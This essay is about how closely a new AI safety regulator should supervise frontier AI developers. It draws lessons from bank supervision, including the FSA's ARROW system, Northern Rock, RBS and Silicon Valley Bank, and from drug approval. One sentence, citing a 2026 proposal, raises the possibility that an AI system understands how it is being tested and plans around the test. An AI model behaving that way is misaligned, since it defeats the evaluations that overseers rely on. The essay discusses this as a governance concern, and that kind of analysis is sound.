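# How intensively a new AI safety regulator should supervise AI developers

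## What supervision is and how its intensity can vary

Supervision is the continuing oversight of particular companies by officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. Banks have been supervised the longest. In the US, state governments were supervising them in the early 1800s, and the federal government began in 1863 (Tarullo 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*). Supervision of nuclear power and aviation came later. The European Union and New York State are now setting up offices to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

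An AI safety regulator has to decide how closely and how often to watch each company, how many people to assign, and how readily to step in. People who agree that AI developers need a supervisor still disagree about these choices, partly because "close" supervision can mean several things.

### Supervision, rules and penalties

Most agencies that supervise companies also write rules and punish companies that break them, so the three jobs are easy to confuse. A rule sets a requirement in advance for every company of a certain kind. A penalty follows a breach. Supervision goes on all the time, whether or not a company has broken a rule.

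*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Peter Wills for the research organisation GovAI, defines supervision as a combination of the power to gather information and discretion over how to respond. Supervisors can read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level without first opening an investigation. If they learn something worrying, they can choose whether to offer informal advice, require a change, delay a product or begin formal enforcement. Without that discretion, they would be inspectors working through a checklist. They also need the power to gather information because otherwise they could act only on what the company chose to tell them.

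Tarullo argues that good rules and stiff penalties are not enough because some risks are hard to measure. An environmental agency can measure what a plant puts into the air, but nobody can observe a bank's probability of failure, so bank rules use stand-ins such as minimum capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Banks then adapt to the stand-in. The first international capital rules gave a zero risk weight to credit lines of up to one year and a 50% weight to longer ones, and a large share of credit lines soon ran for just under a year. The banks had broken no rule, but they were carrying more risk than the rule's drafters had assumed. Supervisors could see this happening, although the public could not.

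Many agencies send inspectors to check compliance, which Tarullo treats as an extension of enforcement. He thinks supervision is distinctive because it involves judging whether a lawful practice is defeating the purpose of the law. A column on the economics site VoxEU makes a similar distinction, associating regulation with "hard" information and supervision with "soft" information. AI has the same measurement problem as banking, and probably a worse one. Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, so rules have to rely on proxies such as the computing power used to train it.

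Wills identifies several risks in giving supervisors discretion. Officials may decide arbitrarily, companies may not know how to comply, and the company secrets that supervisors hold make them a target for hackers. Supervisors may also become too deferential to the industry, a form of regulatory capture. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he therefore argues that governments should use supervision only under three conditions, all of which he thinks frontier AI meets: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

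### What a supervisor can turn up or down

Supervision varies in both intensity and intrusiveness. Intensity is the amount of supervisory effort a company receives, in staff, hours, frequency and depth of review. Intrusiveness is how far supervisors reach into the company's own information and decisions. The term "light-touch", used for supervision that leaves most of the work to a company's own management and rarely intervenes, suggests a single scale from light to heavy. Intensity and intrusiveness can each be broken down further. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed public account of their parts, using the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's internal staffing records up to 2014 to describe how it supervised the biggest financial firms in its district.

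Supervision can vary in how much information supervisors collect. The New York teams could request any report or data a firm produced, and they routinely received the papers that went to its managers and board. They also put the same question to several people at a firm, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. More information is not always better, since the volume made it hard to review everything and the teams mostly looked for changes.

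Supervision also varies in frequency. Smaller banks still had the traditional annual examination, which assesses a bank's condition on a single date. The largest had what the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring, with daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports and regular meetings.

Each of the largest firms had its own team of 8 to 21 supervisors, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as cash shortages or computer system failures, added another 9 on average.

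Being on site matters less than one might expect. For about a decade these teams had spent roughly 90% of their hours in offices at the firms they supervised. By 2014 the share was about 55%, and the bank was permanently moving the teams back to its own building. Their access to information did not fall sharply, because they could use the firms' systems remotely. This made desks at the firms less necessary, and managers also hoped that distance would help the analysts stay independent.

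Supervision also varies in what supervisors check. They can examine whether a company has sound processes for finding and controlling its own risks, or they can test the results themselves, for example by checking whether individual transactions comply. The Federal Reserve made firms responsible for managing risk and concentrated on whether their processes were strong, while keeping an independent view of their financial strength. Direct testing was a smaller part of the work. In 2014, the Federal Reserve devoted the equivalent of roughly 190 full-time posts to the largest firms, of which 113 went to routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks, 25 to formal examinations of single firms, and 30 to horizontal reviews, which examine one issue across several companies at once.

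The last dimension of intensity is readiness to intervene. The New York supervisors' measures ranged from an informal "supervisory observation" to a public cease-and-desist order. A supervisor that has such measures may not use them. In *The Making of Good Supervision*, an International Monetary Fund staff paper written after the 2008 financial crisis, Elliott, Narain and colleagues (2010) distinguished the "ability" to supervise, meaning resources and legal authority, from the "will" to act, which includes a willingness to make unpopular decisions. They thought the will was particularly difficult to develop.

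For an AI developer, the two ends of each scale might look like this:

| What can vary | Light setting | Heavy setting |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The developer's public safety reports | Internal test results, documents and staff interviews on demand |
| Frequency | One review a year | Weekly reports and standing meetings |
| Staff | One official for several developers | A full team for each developer |
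| Presence | Officials work from their own office | Officials have desks at the developer |
| Testing | Reading how the developer tests its models | Running the tests again independently |
| Intervention | Private advice | Orders to change or delay a model |

Supervision can be intensive in some respects and light in others. The early Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US agency that chartered national banks, could see much of what banks did but had little power to change it. Its examiners could tell a reckless bank to stop, but if the bank ignored them, the agency's only legal response was to close it, and only if the bank had also broken a statutory requirement. Closing a bank cut off local credit, so the Comptroller often held back. Counting the agency's examiners, or the hours they spent on the books, would therefore have given a misleading idea of how tightly it controlled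 the banks.

### Too little and too much

A supervisor that does too little can miss harms that closer attention would have prevented, but one that does too much can delay useful products or keep them from being released at all. Too much supervision can also make companies use money and skilled staff to answer questions without making anyone safer.

Scholars have studied this pair of errors most in drug approval. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the US Food and Drug Administration puts far too much weight on harm from drugs it allows compared with harm from keeping drugs off the market. (They call the approval of an unsafe drug a Type II error, but other authors call it Type I, so the numbered labels are best avoided.) They give a weight of 1 to a life that a drug saves and a weight *w* to a life that it takes. An agency that wants the most people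 alive sets *w* at 1. An agency that sets *w* at 3 will reject a drug that saves two people for every one it kills.

Much of the tilt towards caution comes from officials' fear of blame. When an approved drug kills a patient, the family knows what happened, but a death for want of an unapproved drug usually looks like a death from the disease. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, a page by critics of the agency, reports that officials have been heavily criticised for withholding approval only in rare cases where patients organised, above all over AIDS. Such pressure can speed up approval, though. After complaints that Americans were getting drugs later than Europeans, Congress introduced review deadlines and company fees in 1992, and the median approval time for a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003.

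For the same reason, too little supervision is the more visible error in banking once a bank has failed. The failure is public and prompts an inquiry, while nobody can count the failures that good supervision prevented. This should make supervisors strict. Before any bank fails, however, the visible harm is the lending that supervisors discourage, and Tarullo points out that in normal times hardly any voters or interest groups want less credit. In 2006 the US banking agencies proposed guidance to rein in commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties attacked it as a threat to growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many of them with heavy losses on such loans. Supervisors therefore tend to face pressure to loosen before a disaster and to tighten after it. The danger is that they overcorrect in response to complaints or a failure, making a change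 that does more harm than good.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also argue that if two drugs carry the same expected risk but one is less well understood, an agency that can revisit its decision should prefer the uncertain drug, because experience will show whether it is better or worse than it looked. This is a serious argument against regulating a technology severely just because it is new. But it depends on being able to back out, since learning from a mistake has little value when the mistake is permanent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI laboratories by contract, observes that existing forms of oversight grew up around risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo, and it lists irreversibility among the ways frontier AI differs.

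### Reacting to conduct and allocating by risk

Regulators have two well-known ways of deciding which companies to treat more strictly. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* sets out one of them, which arranges a regulator's measures in a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most dealings with companies should begin and end. Above it, in order, are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up a level if the company does not cooperate, and moves back down once it does. Persuasion is cheap and keeps the goodwill of companies that would have complied anyway, and it works on the others because they can see that harsher measures may follow.

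This approach works only if the regulator has measures in the middle of the pyramid. The early Comptroller had only those at the base and the tip, so banks could defy its threats. Congress filled the gap slowly, giving the banking agencies cease-and-desist orders and the power to remove bank officials in 1966, and civil fines in 1978. Wills recommends a similar sequence for AI, starting with informal guidance and escalating to closer supervision or stronger measures only if a problem calls for it.

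Risk-based supervision allocates effort before a company has done anything wrong, based on estimates of how much harm it could cause and how likely that harm is. The New York Fed, for example, generally assigned larger teams to larger and more complex firms. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, uses data on examiners to describe how their effort varied with a bank's size and risk.

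Risk-based supervision assigns more people to a large developer that trains one of the most capable models in the world, even if it answers every question promptly. Responsive regulation reserves its sterner measures for a developer that stalls, even if it is small and its model is modest. A regulator can do both, since how closely to watch a company and how severely to treat it are different decisions. Wills counts the prospect of lighter oversight among the incentives for companies to be forthcoming, and it probably is one, but watching a company less because it cooperates is a problem, since its model can do just as much damage as an evasive company's. Responsive regulation's pyramid also depends on the regulator having another chance to act, so if the first serious breach could be catastrophic, the regulator has to be able to skip levels.

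### Why the choice is hard for a new AI regulator

Bank supervisors can base a bank's risk score on decades of records of bank failures and past examinations. A new AI regulator has no such records for the industry or for any one company, and Wills concedes that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. Its early risk scores will therefore be closer to informed guesses than to measurements.

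The companies also know far more than the regulator does. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models a regulator that can veto a product from a better-informed firm after seeing the firm's experiments. When the experiments are short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from firms that can experiment cheaply, which tend to be larger, and it wrongly rejects mainly small firms' products. When the experiments are long, the pattern reverses. The model is stylised and was not built for AI, but it suggests that a regulator relying on developers' own tests should not expect to make the same mistakes with every developer.

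Assessments can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing these models, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so an assessment of a developer from months ago may reveal little about the model it is training now. *Who Can Say No?* adds that the system may be able to understand how it is being tested and plan around the test, a difficulty bank examiners never had.

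A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the large firms that develop frontier AI as entities, the way finance and insurance are regulated, because risky products change quickly in those industries too. Since there are only a handful of these firms, a government can afford a dedicated team for each. But the regulator also has few firms to compare, and a mistake about any one of them would have large consequences.

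Supervisors may also have to decide how much safety to aim for. Tarullo notes that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. In the 1960s, few detailed rules were in force, so examiners in effect decided case by case how to balance lending against the risk of bank failures. Capital and liquidity rules now set much of that balance. An AI regulator that starts before comparable rules exist will be in a position closer to that of the 1960s examiners, and how intensively it supervises will partly determine how much risk the public bears.

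## The UK Financial Services Authority: risk-based and light-touch supervision before 2008

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised Britain's banks, insurers and investment firms from the late 1990s until 2013, and regulators abroad admired its risk-based approach. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, found that countries including France and Colombia used its model. Two banks the FSA supervised, Northern Rock in 2007 and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in 2008, needed emergency support from the Bank of England. The FSA investigated its own work on both banks and found that supervisors had not followed its system properly at Northern Rock, but had mostly followed it at RBS, which still failed.

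### How the ARROW system worked

The FSA called its system ARROW. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland*, which the FSA's Board published in 2011, explains that supervisors scored each firm's risk as impact multiplied by probability. Impact was the harm that trouble at the firm could do to the FSA's legal objectives, and the FSA calculated it mainly from figures in the firm's regular returns. Probability depended more on judgement. Supervisors assessed the risk of the firm's products and lines of business, then adjusted for its controls, its management and culture, and its capital and liquidity (the cash it could quickly get to pay what it owed).

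The FSA periodically carried out full assessments. For a large bank, supervisors planned the work, visited the bank and presented their findings to a panel that included staff from other departments, who could challenge them. The FSA then wrote to the bank's board about the risks it had found. This "ARROW letter" came with a Risk Mitigation Programme, a list of required actions that set out the result the FSA wanted on each issue, who had to act and by when. The bank had to carry out most of the actions itself, and supervisors often relied on it to confirm that it had done so.

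The next full assessment came between one and four years later, with longer gaps for firms that looked safer. Between assessments, the FSA supervised high-impact firms through scheduled meetings with senior managers, which it called "close and continuous" supervision, and usually a desk-based review halfway through. A separate department monitored the capital and liquidity returns and alerted supervisors to breaches. The FSA later concluded that this division of work had made supervisors slow to react, because they paid too little attention to a bank's capital and liquidity until someone reported a problem.

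Multiplying impact by probability looks sensible, but the result depends heavily on the number that supervisors know least about. Suppose a regulator has 30 supervisors for two banks and divides them in proportion to each bank's score:

| | Harm if it fails | Estimated yearly chance of failure | Score | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Small lender | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20 |

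The small lender gets twice as many supervisors, although the large bank's failure would do ten times as much harm. If the large bank's true chance of failure is 5% rather than 1%, its score should be 50 rather than 10, and it should have about 21 of the 30 supervisors. The same error of four percentage points at the small lender would move its score only from 20 to 24. A bank with a 5% chance of failing each year has about a 60% chance of surviving ten years, so ten years without a failure is weak evidence that it was safe, and supervisors will not discover the mistake quickly from experience.

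Every high-impact firm had a supervision team, and the FSA did not divide its staff by a formula this crude. But a firm's probability score did influence how often and how thoroughly the FSA examined it. None of the largest UK banks scored "High" for probability until May 2008, eight months after Northern Rock's rescue.

### Northern Rock: a system that staff did not follow

Northern Rock was a former building society that relied on wholesale money markets for its funding, while its competitors had large deposit bases. In February 2006 an FSA panel decided that the bank deserved the lightest supervisory regime and lengthened the gap between its full assessments from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The markets seized up eighteen months later, a year and a half before the next assessment was due.

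The panel had little chance of noticing the problem. The FSA did not require supervisors to give it any developed financial analysis, so they gave it none, and nobody compared Northern Rock's funding with that of other banks. The FSA's internal auditors could not fully check the panel's reasoning afterwards because staff had kept no formal records of key meetings.

Supervision between assessments was also thin. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports from the audit that supervisors held eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. There were none in 2005 and only one in 2006. Five of the eight were on a single day, and two were telephone calls. In 2007 alone, up to the same date, the five largest retail banks had an average of 43 such meetings. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a Risk Mitigation Programme. Until June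 2006 it belonged to a department that mainly supervised insurers, and then to a team whose only other firm was an insurance group. It joined the other banks in February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it over the period, and The CFO adds that none of them met its senior management.

The FSA published a summary of the audit in March 2008 and treated these problems as a failure of execution. The auditors put Northern Rock at the extreme end of the firms they had reviewed and supported the risk-based framework itself. The Board reaffirmed its general philosophy. Management promised more staff, a minimum team size for every high-impact firm and more attention to liquidity.

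This diagnosis understated the framework's faults. The team supervising Northern Rock was careless, but the framework allowed a three-year gap between assessments, and its procedures let a panel approve that gap without financial analysis.

### RBS: a system that staff mostly followed

RBS was a far bigger bank, with 226,400 employees and a presence in more than 50 countries by the end of 2007. The FSA report shows that RBS's supervisors had serious concerns in 2005. They identified the size, concentration and growth of its commercial property lending as a key risk and considered capping its commercial lending. In line with the FSA's philosophy, however, they decided that growth targets were a matter for the bank's executives and board, and asked for better stress tests instead. They also had doubts about the bank's cooperation. Their list of required actions that year covered 42 issues.

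In 2006 the FSA introduced the "regulatory dividend". A firm that had good controls and dealt openly with the FSA could expect lighter treatment, such as lower capital requirements, less frequent assessments or a shorter list of actions. RBS received the dividend in 2006 and 2007 because its supervisors thought its controls and its relationship with them had improved. Its list of actions fell to 16 issues in 2007.

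The FSA sent the letter announcing this on 25 October 2007, after Northern Rock's rescue. RBS had just led a consortium in a contested takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. It had made only limited checks on what it was buying and had paid with borrowed money, some of it short-term. The letter left out the risks of the takeover, which the FSA planned to assess in the second half of 2008. By 7 October 2008 RBS could no longer fund itself. The shrinking list had reflected the supervisors' trust in the bank and was very little evidence that the bank was getting safer.

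The FSA later called the dividend a flawed and potentially dangerous idea, because it rewarded firms for cooperation and adequate controls that should have been the minimum. Good relations could also weaken supervision. In 2005, the supervisors showed RBS's chief executive a draft of their letter to the board, as was their usual practice, and he proposed changes. The FSA's reviewers thought the supervisors should have refused two of them. One may have hidden from the board that the FSA had not always found the executives constructive, and the other may have weakened a warning about the bank's corporate lending.

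The FSA's team supervising RBS was very small for a bank of that size. It had 7 people at the start of 2005, 5 by September 2007 and 4.5 a month later. Managers had adopted a policy of "fewer, better staff" in 2006, and in February 2007 they merged the RBS and Barclays teams, leaving 12 people for both banks. One of them covered investment banking at both. That person left in September 2007, and for seven months a colleague did the job on top of existing duties. By June 2011 the FSA had 23 people supervising RBS alone.

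Two FSA-wide projects took up much of the remaining time: approving the risk models that banks would use under Basel II, the new international capital rules, and a consumer protection campaign called Treating Customers Fairly. The FSA concluded that the Basel II work had not made RBS or any other major bank significantly more resilient in the crisis.

The FSA supervised RBS frequently but did very little testing. Its RBS team held 511 meetings between 2005 and October 2008, more than the average of 472 for its peer group. But the FSA looked at systems and controls rather than the underlying business risks, so supervisors did little direct analysis of what the bank owned.

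The reviewers found that the team was experienced and had largely done what its managers expected. The one clear exception they identified was that the team never definitively established RBS's capital position at the end of March 2008. They also thought the FSA should have recognised the ABN AMRO takeover as a reason to set its normal approach aside. They put most of the responsibility on the senior managers who had designed that approach.

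| | Northern Rock | RBS |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between full assessments | Lengthened from two years to three | Two years |
| Close and continuous meetings | 8, January 2005 to August 2007 | 119, 2005 to October 2008 |
| Required actions | No programme | 42 issues in 2005, 16 in 2007 |
| Supervisors | In insurance-focused teams until February 2007 | Experienced banking supervisors |
| What reviewers found | Staff fell short of FSA practice | Staff mostly followed FSA practice, which was deficient |

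The two failures call for different remedies. Better training and closer checks on staff would have helped at Northern Rock. At RBS, supervisors were supposed to trust the bank, and these measures would have made them follow that approach more closely.

### Why the FSA chose a light touch

The FSA Board could have challenged the design, but it rarely discussed the financial soundness of banks. Between January 2006 and July 2007, this was the subject of one of the 61 major topics on the Board's agenda and one of the 110 items in the chief executive's reports. The minutes were brief, though, and some members recalled informal discussions in which they had judged the risks manageable. The Board focused mostly on how firms treated their customers, which had been the subject of several recent scandals.

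Politicians were also pushing for less supervision. The Hampton Review, Sir Philip Hampton's 2005 report on reducing the burden of inspections, endorsed the risk-based frameworks of the FSA and three other agencies and recommended the approach to every UK regulator. Black and Baldwin note that following this approach later became a statutory duty. In May 2005 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The same month the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, worried in a speech that heavy-handed supervision by the FSA was holding back business. The FSA's chairman wrote to reassure him, pointing out that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the largest banks in the country. According to the FSA report, the Board saw this letter and did not object.

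"Light touch" was mainly the politicians' phrase, while the FSA preferred "risk-based" and "principles-based". Risk-based supervision isn't necessarily light, since a regulator could decide that its biggest banks need very heavy supervision. But the FSA's method made light supervision easy to justify, because a bank with a low probability score seemed to need nothing more.

### The case for the defence

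RBS was fragile in good part because regulators from all the major countries, including the FSA, had agreed international capital rules that turned out to be badly deficient. But the FSA also gave liquidity a low priority. No international liquidity standard existed at the time, so the FSA could have tightened its own without waiting for other countries. RBS collapsed when it could no longer replace its overnight borrowing. The FSA's own Turner Review of 2009 also found that some countries that had agreed to the same capital rules assigned far more staff to supervising their largest banks.

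There was also a worldwide consensus that financial innovation had made banking safer. This makes the FSA's error understandable, but it counts against the design of ARROW, because supervisors who rely on a bank's managers to identify its risks will tend to miss whatever the managers miss. The consensus doesn't fully explain the error, however. The FSA's RBS supervision team did see the danger in commercial property in 2005, but the FSA's philosophy gave the team a reason to leave the matter to the bank.

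The FSA Board said in 2008 that a bank's directors and managers are primarily responsible for keeping it sound. That is true, and the managers of both banks made the decisions that ruined them. But managers work for shareholders, who do not bear the full cost when a large bank fails. Black and Baldwin make the related point that a firm's controls may be adequate for its own purposes but not for the regulator's.

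The strongest point in the defence is that better supervision might not have saved either bank. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said it was impossible to judge whether it would have saved Northern Rock. The FSA report says that if the regulator's leaders had proposed higher capital requirements or limits on growth before the summer of 2007, they would almost certainly have faced complaints that they were harming London's competitiveness. That is probably right, but the leaders had not tested how much resistance they could overcome, and had instead advertised how small their teams were. The report was written with hindsight, and the FSA had an interest in showing how much it had changed. The report's staffing figures and agenda counts are still strong evidence, because they were just as available in 2007.

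### What is wrong with scoring risk

Black and Baldwin wrote soon after the crisis, drawing on regulators of food, the environment and workplaces as well as finance. They accept that no regulator can check everything, and credit risk-based frameworks with making regulators choose their priorities openly. But they object that a score looks more precise than the knowledge behind it. Slips and trips at work happen often enough for a regulator to estimate how likely they are, but rare events provide too few cases, so any probability attached to them is mostly judgement.

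Supervisors tend to make that judgement too favourably. Some regulators reviewed their old assessments and found that supervisors had routinely overrated the quality of firms' management and controls, by about 30%. In a system like ARROW, good controls lower the probability score, and a low score leads to less scrutiny. Supervisors who overrate a firm's controls are therefore less likely to discover their mistake.

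Black and Baldwin also describe "model myopia", in which officials become committed to the risks that the framework already lists. Following the framework is safest for an official's career, so new dangers go unreported. Hampton had recommended a small amount of random inspection to check the scores. Black and Baldwin think this works only if inspectors set the framework aside during these visits, since otherwise they will look for the same things as before. They also mention that Canada's bank regulator asks supervisors to record whether each risk is rising or falling, and that it set up a committee on emerging risks during the crisis.

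Scoring firms one at a time can also miss dangers that build up across an industry. Before 2008, the links between institutions were concentrating risk, while regulators believed that banks were spreading it by packaging loans and selling them on. No single bank's score could have shown the concentration.

Even if a regulator scores risk correctly, it also needs to know how much its efforts would reduce that risk. Black and Baldwin imagine two companies, Millco and Scatterco. Millco presents 80 units of risk, and £5,000 of enforcement effort would cut this to 20 because the company is well organised and willing to listen. Scatterco presents 90 units, but the same £5,000 would only cut this to 70 because the company is disorganised and spread over many sites. A regulator that always goes to the highest score would reduce risk by 20 units when it could have reduced it by 60. The example assumes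 that regulators can measure what their efforts achieve, and Black and Baldwin admit that regulators usually cannot when the risk is rare.

They recommend assessing a firm's willingness to respond separately from the risk it presents. Under the regulatory dividend, the FSA instead treated RBS's improved cooperation as a reason to supervise the bank less closely.

Finally, they argue that a regulator needs a "political licence", meaning enough political support to act against powerful firms. Risk-based regulators are especially exposed because they openly decide to leave some firms mostly alone, and must explain themselves if one of those firms fails.

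I think the critique is right about the weaknesses of ARROW.

The FSA's experience is less helpful in showing what should replace its approach. Black and Baldwin want regulators to use more qualitative judgement, but RBS's supervisors relied on qualitative judgement when they concluded that the bank's controls had improved.

### Intensive supervision, and the pressure to loosen it

The FSA quickly changed its approach to supervision, describing the new approach from 2008 as more intensive and intrusive. Its number of risk specialists rose from 87 in October 2008 to 253 by June 2011. In early 2010 it began a Core Prudential Programme for the eight largest deposit-takers. Over two years, supervisors and specialists examined each bank's business model, risk management, governance, capital and liquidity in depth. More than 50 people worked on the review of RBS.

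The FSA carried out this work at each bank "irrespective of its current level of risk". It was therefore a baseline programme, the minimum supervision a company receives however well it appears to perform. A low probability score could no longer reduce scrutiny of the largest banks below that minimum. The FSA's report does not estimate what the extra supervision cost or what it prevented, so it does not show whether the tightening went too far.

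In June 2010 a new government decided to break up the FSA, and in 2013 two bodies replaced it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals with how firms treat customers and behave in markets. With separate bodies doing these jobs, a consumer scandal is less likely to distract supervisors from the soundness of banks.

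Political pressure to support growth has since returned. The FSA only had to take account of Britain's competitiveness, whereas the PRA has a secondary legal objective to facilitate competitiveness and growth. In March 2025 the FCA published a five-year strategy that promised less intensive supervision for some firms. The test, as quoted in Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new 5 year strategy for 2025 2030* (2025), is whether they are "demonstrably seeking to do the right thing". The FSA had similarly offered firms its regulatory dividend in return for "doing the right thing". The risk is smaller this time, because the PRA, not the FCA, is responsible for the soundness of the big banks.

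The PRA has also loosened its routine. In January 2026 the Bank of England announced that the PRA would hold its main internal review of each firm every two years instead of annually, with larger firms starting to move from March. White (2026), in *Britain's BoE cuts big bank oversight to every two years*, connected the change to political pressure to cut red tape. RBS was also on a two-year cycle, but the supervision between reviews matters more than the interval. The PRA says that regular discussions and ad hoc meetings will continue.

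The PRA's staff cuts may matter more. Its *Prudential Regulation Authority Business Plan 2026/27* (2026) provides for about 140 fewer staff at a regulator that supervises 1,254 firms, with the savings going towards better technology. According to the plan, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also lowered its benchmark for banks' core capital in December 2025, from around 14% of risk-weighted assets to around 13%, citing better risk measurement.

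Katharine Braddick took over the PRA in July 2026, after four years at Barclays. In October she and the FCA proposed ending the yearly certification of about 139,000 staff below senior management (Norman, *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul*, 2026). The regulators estimate that the whole package would save firms £2 billion over ten years. The PRA also wants to raise 128 regulatory thresholds automatically as the economy grows, starting in 2031 (Weightmans, *The Prudential Regulation Authority's Automatic Thresholds Indexation Framework*, 2026). These proposals mostly reduce paperwork, and they would not make supervision nearly as light as it was under the FSA, which had five people supervising RBS.

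Braddick's predecessor, Sam Woods, was more worried about capital. In *Acclimatised*, his last Mansion House speech, Woods (2025) warned that removing some assets from the bank capital regime, as some had suggested, could undermine the resilience the industry had built up since the crisis.

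## The US Federal Reserve and Silicon Valley Bank: problems found but not escalated

After the 2008 crisis, the US Federal Reserve, like the FSA, began to supervise its largest banks more intensively. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew large enough to enter the Fed's programme for large banks in 2021. It failed in March 2023, two days after announcing a loss on its bonds. When it failed, supervisors had 31 formal findings open against it, about three times the number at similar banks. They had known about many of SVB's problems for more than a year but were slow to make the bank fix them.

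### Supervising the largest banks

The teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, averaging 12 supervisors and 9 risk specialists per firm, took this form in 2011. Until then, specialists in areas such as credit or liquidity had moved from firm to firm on short projects. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the share of risk staff who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one firm rose from under 5% to more than 30%. Each team also gained people who studied how the firm made its money, because the crisis had shown that looking mainly at risk controls was too narrow. To stop supervisors from adopting a firm's point of view, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington required team leaders to move on within five years, and they stayed for about 2.3 years on average.

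About half of the teams' work concerned a single firm, and the rest compared several. The best-known comparison, an annual review of capital, covered 33 firms in 2016. The Federal Reserve could restrict a firm's dividends if it objected to the firm's capital plan.

When a team found a weakness, it usually sent the firm a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem was urgent. The SVB count of formal findings includes both. A memorandum of understanding is a stronger, confidential agreement that typically covers several weaknesses. Public orders and fines are stronger still. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the largest firms in New York received about 1,500 findings and 40 stronger measures. The ordinary findings resolved by then had been open for 1.4 years on average. A long list of open findings was therefore normal at a big bank and did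 not reliably signal serious trouble.

### Tiers based on size

The Federal Reserve groups banks for supervision mainly by assets. According to the *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review of SVB, community banks have less than $10 billion, regional banks have $10 billion to $100 billion, and large banks have more than $100 billion. The eight US banks that matter most to the global financial system have a separate supervision programme.

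After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised this threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve also raised the threshold for its own closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. SVB had just over $50 billion at the start of that year, so this change delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. In October 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into categories and gave the smaller ones lighter requirements, an approach it called "tailoring".

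In the meantime, a team of about eight supervised SVB, most of them drawn from examiners of community and regional banks. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank's assets doubled.

SVB moved to the large-bank tier in February 2021. The next month, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco asked for a team of 20, which the Board's staff approved in June. The Federal Reserve reviewers found that nobody had a defined plan for the move, and staff described a "cliff effect" as the whole supervisory routine changed at once. Supervisors had not tightened supervision gradually as the bank grew, partly because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank requirements early. The rules also allowed long transition periods, so SVB would not have faced its first supervisory stress test, which estimates a bank's losses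 in a severe recession, until 2024.

In its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, later recommended involving large-bank supervisors sooner, for example through joint reviews. This advice also applies to AI. If a regulator's authority begins at some level of computing power or revenue, a developer could pass that level within months, so the regulator should plan and hire before it does.

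### What supervisors knew, and when

About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the government insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose market value when interest rates rise, as they began to do in March 2022.

| Date | At the bank | Among its supervisors |
|---|---|---|
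| 2017–2020 | Exceeds its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off | Rate it satisfactory or better every year |
| May 2021 | Assets on their way to $200 billion | Rate its liquidity "Strong", using work from the previous autumn |
| November 2021 | | Issue six findings on liquidity |
| May 2022 | | Issue urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | Begins to fail its own liquidity stress tests | |
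| August 2022 | | Downgrade it for the first time since at least 2017, and plan a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | | Issue a finding on its interest-rate models |
| December 2022 | Has lost $49 billion of client funds during the year | Warn senior officials that liquidity is its greatest exposure |
| 14 February 2023 | | Brief the Board on rising rates, naming SVB |
| 8 March 2023 | Announces a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital | |
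| 9 March 2023 | Loses more than $40 billion in deposits | |
| 10 March 2023 | Expects to lose over $100 billion more | California's regulator closes it, with the memorandum still in draft |

Withdrawals on 9 March and those expected the next day came to about 85% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. In 2008 Washington Mutual, another large US bank, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. Supervisors had spent more than seven months on the memorandum.

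The open findings also show that supervisors had focused more on technology and data than on liquidity or interest-rate risk. Of the 31 findings, 13 were about information technology, data or cybersecurity, six were about liquidity and only one was about interest-rate risk.

### Did weaker rules cause the failure?

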